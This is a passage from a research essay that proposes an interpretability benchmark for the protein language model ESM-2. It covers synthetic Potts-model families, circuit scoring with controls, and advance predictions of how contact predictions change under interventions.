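A stronger benchmark would start with small models that predict contacts in a known way. Researchers could generate artificial protein families from Potts models and use Gupta and colleagues' training method to build two kinds of network. One would identify the family and then apply its stored couplings, as in the family hypothesis. The other would match pairs of short motifs wherever they occur. Both would predict the same contacts for ordinary sequences, so an interpretability method would succeed only if it could tell from the internal activations which network is which. Nobody has shown that this training works for a task as complex as contact prediction, but researchers could simplify the task by using only a few families with short sequences.

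For ESM-2, the benchmark would fix the input pairs, the positions where interventions apply, and a set of proteins kept private. It would score circuits over a range of sizes, using both the contact regression and the Jacobian as readouts. With each effect, it would also report the effect of intervening on matched components from the same layers and the effect of the original intervention on an unrelated task.

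Entrants would also have to predict what the model does on new inputs. An entrant who believes that a group of latents identifies MetXA's family would state in advance which contacts should weaken when researchers remove those latents, and which should appear when they move one segment into an unrelated protein. The score would be the improvement over a simple guess, such as that all contacts weaken equally. This part of the benchmark would work even though ESM-2's true mechanism is unknown, because researchers can measure the model's response.
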